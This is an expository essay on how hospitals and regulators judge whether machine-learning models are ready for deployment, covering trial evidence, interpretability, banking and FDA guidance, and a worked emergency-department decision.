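London's argument for putting outcomes first begins with medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism remains uncertain. They had good evidence of what the drugs did. But plausible explanations have badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they thought this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

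London concludes that doctors should judge a model by testing it carefully against the alternatives. If an opaque model finds more disease than a readable one, insisting on the readable one means missing disease in patients. He also draws a different lesson from the asthma case, that hospitals should use a model only for the decisions it has been validated for.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, add that explanations can give false assurance. They argue that current methods are unlikely to make individual predictions more transparent or less biased. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve those goals, and warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*,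 attributes false assurance to doctors' tendency to assume, when a heat map highlights part of a scan, that the model responded to the feature they would have looked for themselves. The experiment in which heat maps barely protected clinicians from a biased pneumonia model supports this worry.

The best test case for the outcome-first view is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that randomised 105,934 women (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

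| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that came to light before the next round or within two years. These cancers are often aggressive, which is why the trial measured them. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Under a rule set in advance, the AI group would count as no worse if the data ruled out a rise of more than 20%, which they narrowly did.

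The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, while about 82 and 93, respectively, appeared between screenings. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers but prevented only about 11 from appearing between screenings. Some of the others might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Genin and Grote warn about harmless tumours in trials that count detections, because treating them can injure the patient. Researchers would have to follow the women for much longer to find out whether fewer of them died.

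Even so, this is strong evidence. The radiologists found a larger share of the cancers without raising more false alarms, and they had fewer mammograms to read. An explanation of the network could not have shown any of these results.

### What a trial leaves open

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) objects that the results of a drug trial carry over to new hospitals better than the results of a model trial. A network might stop working when a hospital buys a new scanner, whereas aspirin would not. He cites a model for detecting eye disease that had outperformed specialists in development. When Google Health tried it in Thai clinics, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, many of them taken in poor light.

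Supporters of the outcome-first view can reply that each hospital should test the model itself. London and Oakden-Rayner have since co-written a paper with McCradden and others on the value of local evaluation, *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025). Local testing answers much of Grote's objection where a silent trial is enough, since a hospital can run one in a few months, but few hospitals could repeat a randomised trial of 100,000 women.

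Large trials are also slow. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published these results in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial tested version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara. A hospital that buys a later version has to judge how far the results still apply, and the trial provides little evidence for that judgment.

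A trial's average can hide harm to a small group. In the invented hospital described earlier, doctors admit 90% of pneumonia patients with asthma and half of the others. The hospital now runs a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, 100 of them with asthma. In the model group, it sends every asthma patient home because of their low predicted risk and admits everyone else. These are the deaths it should expect:

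| Patients | Usual care | Following the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | 7 | 25 |
| 900 without asthma | 90 | 72 |
| All 1,000 | 97 | 97 |

The trial would find no overall difference in deaths, even though following the model had more than tripled deaths among asthma patients. Researchers would see the harm if they compared asthma patients separately, but they would need a reason to choose asthma from among the 46 features. If only 10 patients in each group had asthma, they could expect about one death under usual care and two or three with the model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

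The hospital also could not ethically run this trial once it suspected the fault, because it would be sending asthma patients home to confirm that more of them die. London's rule of validating each decision would have kept the model out of use, but the hospital would then have needed other evidence to repair the model.

Holm raises an objection that better trials would not remove. He discusses an imagined patient with breast cancer for whom an opaque model recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the model is accurate, but not why it ranks this treatment above the alternatives. Holm argues that she needs the reason in order to share in the decision, though he accepts that validation alone may be enough for some other medical decisions. He is convincing that the patient is owed a reason, but less convincing that it should come from an account of the model. Good evidence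 on survival and side effects under each treatment might help her more, especially if the account of the model could be wrong.

### Good answers that people could not use

Testing a model's answers can also mislead when the people using it affect the result. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to imagine it was their own. One described a student with a sudden, severe headache. The participants had to name conditions that might be causing the problem and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The study randomly assigned them to get help from one of three language models or to use whatever they normally would, such as a web search.

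The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one relevant condition appeared in the answer, from the model alone through to the participant's final answer.

| Relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
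| Named in the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a language model as for people with one. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

Transcripts showed where the information was lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and participants added more details later in only seven of those. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were little better than chance at picking out the right ones. In one case, two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in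 a dark room.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models usually passed a set of medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases they scored above 80% while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios than people did.

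Bean and colleagues collected the data in 2024, and today's models are far stronger. They expected newer models to do better on medical tests, but did not know whether people would get better results by using them. The participants were also not ill, and someone with a frightening headache might describe it more carefully than they did, or less carefully.

This study supports the outcome-first view in one respect, because inspecting GPT-4o's activations would not have revealed that people leave out symptoms. But it also shows that validation has to include the users. The transcripts gave the researchers a different kind of understanding by showing how the decision system failed. They also suggest that an assistant could ask questions, as doctors do, because patients don't know which symptoms matter. Genin and Grote want trials of medical AI to examine how a model changed decisions as well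 as whether outcomes improved.

### When one kind of evidence can stand in for the other

The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* treats a model's accuracy, the faithfulness of its explanations and its benefit to patients as separate properties, and argues that evidence for one should not replace tests of the others. This is a sensible default, but no hospital can test everything, and one kind of evidence is sometimes enough.

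A trial can replace an understanding of how the model works when the hospital will use the same version in the same way, on similar patients, and when the trial could detect the harms that matter. The Swedish trial nearly meets these conditions for ordinary screening. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and missed cancers tended to be discovered whatever the software had predicted. A clinic with the same version and similar equipment could reasonably rely on the trial without an explanation of the network, but it would still need a short silent trial to check that the software could read its images.

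The trial is weaker evidence about rare cancers. Only about 420 women in the AI group had cancer, so a type that made up 1% of cases would have appeared about four times. A clinic worried about such a type could test the software on stored images of it, which would measure detection but not the effect on patients.

Understanding a model can most easily replace a trial when it gives a reason to reject the model. The asthma rule was reason enough to keep a model from deciding admissions, and nobody had to wait for deaths to confirm the danger. Approval is much harder to justify this way, because a model with sensible terms may still predict the wrong target, or its users may ignore it.

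However, reading a model can settle some questions about its output that no practical trial could. If an additive model uses age in only one term, and that term's curve never falls, raising a patient's age while leaving everything else unchanged can never lower the predicted risk. This is true of every possible patient, including kinds so rare that the hospital would need decades to see enough of them for a trial. The hospital would still need evidence from patients to know whether acting on the predictions saves lives.

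A hospital can also combine trial evidence with an understanding of the model when the model changes after its trial. If the hospital edits one term of an additive model, it can work out exactly which kinds of patient would get a different decision and gather new evidence only about them. If a developer instead retrains an opaque network, the hospital can run both versions on stored cases and examine the ones where they disagree. This check is useful but covers only the kinds of patient in those records, so the hospital has less reason to assume that the old trial still applies to everyone else.

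## Deciding whether to deploy

By this stage, a hospital has separate findings about the model's target, the evidence it relies on, its terms, the people who reviewed it and its results on live patients, and must turn them into one decision. Regulators, engineers and researchers have published several procedures for judging whether a model is ready, which differ in how much an assessor needs to know about how the model works.

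### Guidance for American banks

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the replacement for SR 11-7, called SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes two kinds of evidence that a bank should normally gather before it first uses a model.

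Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the developers' choices of data, assumptions and method, and the tests the developers ran. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's output with what later happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones.

Outcomes analysis and a review of how the model was developed can each catch faults that the other misses. For example, outcomes analysis might reveal no problem with a credit model trained only on approved loans, but a reviewer who asked how the developers chose their data would notice that it left out rejected applicants.

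Reviewers can check the theory behind some models. For others, the regulators suggest that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical. Reading an additive model's curves would count as an interpretability measure. But a bank could choose the comparison instead, which might not reveal a fault if models trained on the same records share it, as the pneumonia models did.

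The regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from reviewers with relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get a model changed. They do not ask banks to measure how many faults these reviewers miss.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that supervisors will not criticize banks for ignoring the guidance, although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe or unlawful practices. Regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly, so a bank that wants to use a language model to answer customers has to rely on its own risk management. In April, regulators planned to ask banks how they use such systems.

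### Google's ML Test Score

In 2017 Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google published *The ML Test Score*, a list of 28 readiness tests drawn from the company's own systems. The list has four sections of seven tests each: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the results, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals.

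Suppose a team automates six data tests, five model tests and six infrastructure tests, but runs only three monitoring tests, all by hand. Its totals are 6, 5, 6 and 1.5, and its final score is the lowest of these, 1.5. Breck and colleagues describe a score between 1 and 2 as a first pass that may need more investment, and a score above 5 as exceptional. The team can raise its score only by improving its monitoring.

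Few of the tests concern a model's reasoning. One checks that engineers can follow the computation for a single example step by step, mainly to help them find out why a model is behaving oddly. Another tests the code that defines the model. Breck and colleagues want evidence that this code produces good predictions "for the expected reasons", by which they mean that the algorithm runs as its programmers intended. For instance, one part of a network might be meant to run exactly once for each item of input. A network that had learned the asthma pattern could pass both tests.

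The test most likely to expose that pattern checks whether better scores in development bring better results in use. Breck and colleagues suggest doing this with a small experiment on live users, which is reasonable for advertisements, but a hospital running such an experiment would have to let the model make decisions about patients.

The list is better at finding engineering faults. One test checks that the model receives the same input values in use as in training, which might have caught the image format problem in Toronto before the silent trial. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that this mismatch had caused problems for many of them, yet the test for it was among those they ran least often. One of the teams thought its speech system could not be biased because it received only numbers. When the interviewers asked how well the system worked for speakers of African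 American Vernacular English, the team realised that it had not considered this.

### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to manage risks throughout a system's life, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. They must also design the system so that people can oversee and override it, and make it transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, though the act does not ban opaque models.

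These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because the technical standards that developers would use to comply were late. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of uses that, according to the National Law Review, includes credit assessment, employment and education. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. A system already in use by the relevant date generally falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

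The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for exclusion. One is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA recommends that developers describe the inputs, general method, data and validation results in plain language, and tell the clinician when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. According to a legal analysis, Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software*, the agency considers whether the clinician can understand the basis for a recommendation, regardless of whether the software uses machine learning.

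Software for urgent decisions cannot meet this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that analyses medical images fails a separate condition. Both kinds remain under FDA oversight, though neither is banned. The exclusion protects patients only if clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation also notice when the recommendation is wrong, and the experiments with heat maps and visible coefficients give little reason to expect that they will.

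For AI that does count as a device, the FDA published draft recommendations in January 2025. Under the draft, developers would describe a model in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent one. Such a description covers how the developers made the model, but someone could use it to rebuild a neural network without being able to say why the network flagged a particular patient. The recommendations on test results are more demanding. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the agency suggests that at least three American sites in different regions may be appropriate. Developers would also report results separately by patient group, site and equipment.

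The FDA plans to finalise this draft in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and to draft advice on generative AI, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). It has already published a discussion paper on generative devices, which sets no requirements. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper's main idea as a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors. A developer would test the device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use.

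### Whether the institution is ready

A good model can still fail if the organisation that receives it cannot use it properly. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) proposes assessing the institution as well as the model. The work grew out of two projects that stalled in a large public school system even though the technology looked promising.

In one project, a team estimated children's body measurements from photographs to find pupils who might need a referral. It collected its first data and built an early model within two months. Getting approval and access to collect data at more schools took over six more months, and the school calendar limited when the team could work. The other project's team looked for early signs of learning difficulties in recordings of children reading aloud. Before any wider use, reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score,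 a comparison with existing screening, protection against stigmatising labels and a formal route for referring children to specialists.

Legara and colleagues group such conditions under five headings:

- approvals, training and fit with daily work
- access to representative data
- qualified people to review the output and act on it
- money to maintain the system after the pilot
- a legal basis for collecting and sharing the data

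The framework does not combine its five conditions into a score. Some gaps should stop a deployment, such as an unresolved question about whether sharing the data is legal. Others, such as too few trained operators, may justify a limited pilot, and some only need monitoring. The framework comes from two projects in one school system, and nobody has tested whether institutions that meet all five conditions have better deployments. But its questions are easy to ask, and studying the model would not answer them.

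The table compares these procedures.

| Procedure | What assessors learn about how the model works | What they learn about results | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Conceptual soundness, perhaps through interpretability measures | Outcomes analysis | In use, not enforceable |
| ML Test Score | Step-by-step computation for one example | Quality overall and for important groups, before and after launch | Voluntary |
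| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Enough for users to interpret the output | Accuracy and robustness | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA exclusion for decision support | The basis for each recommendation | A summary of validation for clinicians | Legal exclusion with non-binding guidance |
| FDA draft for AI devices | Design and training | External validation and results by group | Draft |
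| Institutional readiness | Nothing | Nothing directly | Proposal |

### How the findings combine

Of these procedures, only the ML Test Score has a fixed rule for combining results. If a hospital averages the results, a model with a dangerous flaw can pass because it did well on other checks. Suppose the hospital marks a model out of 10 on five checks and requires an average of 7. A model with marks of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2 passes with an average of 7.6, even if the 2 is for a term that would send home patients who need a bed.

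Giving each finding its own outcome, and using the model only in ways that every finding allows, is more useful than going by the lowest mark, as Breck and colleagues do. Their rule would stop this model, but the hospital would still not know what to do next. It would also stop a good model that got a poor mark for something trivial. Five outcomes cover most findings.

| Outcome | When it fits |
|---|---|
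| Approve | The result meets a standard that the hospital set before the check |
| Repair and retest | Reviewers know the cause of a fault and the developers can change it |
| Restrict the use | The fault remains, but the hospital can choose a use in which it does little harm |
| Extend the silent trial | The trial has found no fault, but has too few cases to meet the standard |
| Reject | The target is wrong for the decision, or a serious fault has neither a repair nor a safe restriction |

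The hospital should write down its standards before it sees any results, because afterwards it is too easy to argue that whatever the model achieved is good enough.

The order of the checks also matters. A repair changes the model, so the hospital has to repeat any test that the repair could affect, and cases from a silent trial of the old version may no longer count. Checking that the model predicts the right target comes first. The model that predicted health costs would have failed that check, however high its AUC.

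Restricted use is a normal outcome in banking too. Under SR 26-2, a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete if it gives more attention to the model's limitations, tells the relevant people about them, and considers controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

### A worked decision

A hypothetical hospital wants to shorten waits for adults who come to its emergency department with a chest infection. A doctor now sees every patient. The hospital has an additive model that estimates each patient's risk of needing hospital care within 30 days. It proposes to let nurses send home patients the model marks as low risk, without a doctor seeing them.

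Before testing, the hospital sets four standards. The model must rank patients better than the existing risk score, which has an AUC of 0.82. No term may contradict medical knowledge without a good explanation. Accuracy in any important group of patients may be at most 5 percentage points below overall accuracy. Fewer than 1 in 2,000 patients marked low risk may be dangerous misses, meaning that they die or need intensive care within three days. The hospital also counts a low-risk patient as a dangerous miss if two doctors who read the notes think treatment probably saved the patient, because otherwise good care would hide the model's mistakes.

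The model's AUC is 0.86, which meets the first standard.

Reviewers then read the model's terms and find that heart failure lowers the predicted risk. A doctor explains that when the department sends home patients with heart failure, its doctors arrange daily visits from a nurse, so these patients seldom come back. Under the proposal, no doctor would see low-risk patients, so nobody would arrange the visits. The hospital replaces the heart failure term with one based on studies of patients who had no such visits. The AUC falls by 0.003, to 0.857, which still beats the existing score. The reviewers also check that patients with heart failure no longer get lower predictions than similar patients without it.

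The next problem is harder to repair. Most patients who needed hospital care had come by ambulance, so the model treats arriving on foot as evidence that a patient doesn't need it. The 2,000 test patients include 60 conflicting cases, in which the way the patient arrived suggests the wrong answer. Most of these patients walked in but needed hospital care. The repaired model correctly classifies 1,760 of the 2,000 patients (88%), but only 43 of the 60 conflicting cases (71.7%). Its accuracy on the other 1,940 patients is 88.5%, so the conflicting cases lower its overall accuracy by only half a percentage point.

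Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a model that was right 88% of the time would do this badly in fewer than one in a thousand samples of 60 cases. The cases don't seem unusually hard either. Two doctors who judge the same records, without knowing how the patients arrived, get 51 and 53 right.

The developers try removing the term for ambulance arrival, but the model then gets only 44 of the 60 right. Other features, such as how soon a nurse ordered blood tests, probably carry much of the same information. The developers put the term back. The hospital cannot exempt the conflicting cases, because it finds out which patients are affected only when they become ill.

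Finally, the hospital runs a silent trial of the repaired model for ten months. The model marks 3,000 patients as low risk, and none of them is a dangerous miss. By the 3/n rule, this supports a dangerous-miss rate below 1 in 1,000. The standard is 1 in 2,000, and showing that the model meets it would take 6,000 cases without a miss.

| Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AUC of 0.86, against 0.82 for the existing score | Approve |
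| Heart failure lowers risk; the repair costs 0.003 | Repair and retest, now done |
| 88% accuracy overall, 71.7% on 60 conflicting cases | Restrict the use |
| No dangerous miss in 3,000 low-risk cases | Extend the silent trial to 6,000 |

The hospital cannot approve the proposal, because nurses would send home too many people who had walked in and needed care. Rejecting it would waste a model that ranks patients better than the existing score. The hospital therefore looks for a use in which the remaining fault does little harm, and decides that nurses may use the model to get a patient seen by a doctor sooner, but not to send anyone home. Nurses see a flag only on high-risk patients, and a doctor still sees everyone. If the model misses someone who walked in, that person gets roughly the care they would have had without it.

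Flagged patients move ahead of others in the queue, and staff may take the absence of a flag as reassurance. The FDA warns about this kind of mistake, in which people fail to act because software did not prompt them. The hospital therefore tracks how long unflagged patients wait and how often doctors find that one of them is seriously ill. It also turns the flags off between 2 and 6 a.m., when there are too few doctors to respond to them, a staffing problem that a better model would not fix.

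The silent trial continues while the flags are in use, because the software still records, without showing anyone, which patients it would have marked as low risk. At the same rate, the trial will reach 6,000 cases in another ten months. The hospital should decide now what it will do if a dangerous miss occurs. With one miss, the trial would need about 9,500 cases to support a rate below 1 in 2,000. Even a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a one in four chance of a miss in the next 3,000 cases, so one miss would not prove that the model is unsafe. But letting the trial continue after a miss also makes the test easier to pass. A model whose true rate was exactly 1 in 2,000 would have a 5% chance of passing at 6,000 cases, and nearly 8% if the hospital let the trial continue to 9,500 after one miss.

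Even a clean result at 6,000 would not be enough to let the model send people home. It would show that deaths and emergencies are rare among low-risk patients, but the model would still underestimate the risk for people who walk in. The developers also have to fix that fault, and the fix may change the model enough that the count has to start again.

### What the record should state

The hospital needs a written record of this decision because people who were not present when it was made will have to apply it. SR 26-2 recommends documentation partly for this reason and partly because it helps a bank track recommendations and exceptions. The hospital's record could contain the following entries.

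| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | The repaired model, with the software and settings used in the silent trial |
| Permitted use | Flagging high-risk adults with a chest infection for earlier review by a doctor, except from 2 to 6 a.m. |
| Forbidden use | Sending anyone home, or replacing a doctor's review |
| Target | Hospital care within 30 days, which partly reflects doctors' own decisions to admit |
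| Evidence | AUC of 0.857; 1,760 of 2,000 test cases right; 43 of 60 conflicting cases right; no dangerous miss in 3,000 |
| Repair | The old and new heart failure terms, the studies behind the new one, and the doctors who approved it |
| Known fault | Underestimates risk for people who walk in; removing the arrival term did not fix it |
| Conditions for wider use | 6,000 low-risk cases without a dangerous miss, and a repair for the known fault |
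| People | Who decided, who objected and why, and who can switch the flags off |

The evidence should include counts as well as percentages, so that readers can judge how strong a conclusion each result supports. It should also include failed repairs. Otherwise, the next team might remove the arrival term and assume that the problem is solved.

The software should enforce the restrictions where it can. Hiding a low-risk label from nurses prevents them from acting on it, while a policy telling them to ignore the label would depend on everyone remembering the policy on a busy night.

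### What reopens the decision

The hospital approved one version of the model for one use under particular conditions, so it should also list the changes that would undermine its evidence.

Changes to the model are the most obvious, and the hospital can plan for routine ones. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) sets out how medical device developers can do this. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan describes which changes a developer will make and how it will assess them. The hospital could decide in advance that yearly adjustments to the model's baseline need only a check of calibration and of the patients whose flags would change. Adding a feature or retraining the whole model would need a new assessment.

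The inputs can change while the model stays the same. A new blood test machine might report results in different units, or a redesigned form might record ambulance arrivals differently. The FDA's draft guidance for AI devices lists other causes that developers should monitor, including new kinds of patients, missing or duplicated data, and changes in how people use the device.

A change in treatment is easier to overlook. Suppose the hospital starts arranging daily home visits for patients with chronic lung disease. Fewer of them will return to the hospital, and a model retrained on the new records may learn that lung disease lowers risk. The department that arranges the visits may not know that the model exists, so the record should name someone in each relevant department who will report such changes.

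New uses also need a new decision. If another department wants the flags for patients with chest pain, the evidence from chest infections does not cover those patients. The Federal Reserve similarly advises banks to consider extra analysis and review the controls before using a model beyond its original purpose. A proposal to shorten the doctor's review of unflagged patients also needs a new decision, even though the model is unchanged.

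After events such as a sudden change in how many patients the model flags, or evidence that unflagged patients are waiting longer and coming to harm, the hospital should suspend the flags until someone has investigated. Breck and colleagues recommend that teams practise returning to an earlier version of a model before they have to do it in an emergency. For this hospital, that means practising a shift without flags, with nurses ordering the queue as they did before the model.
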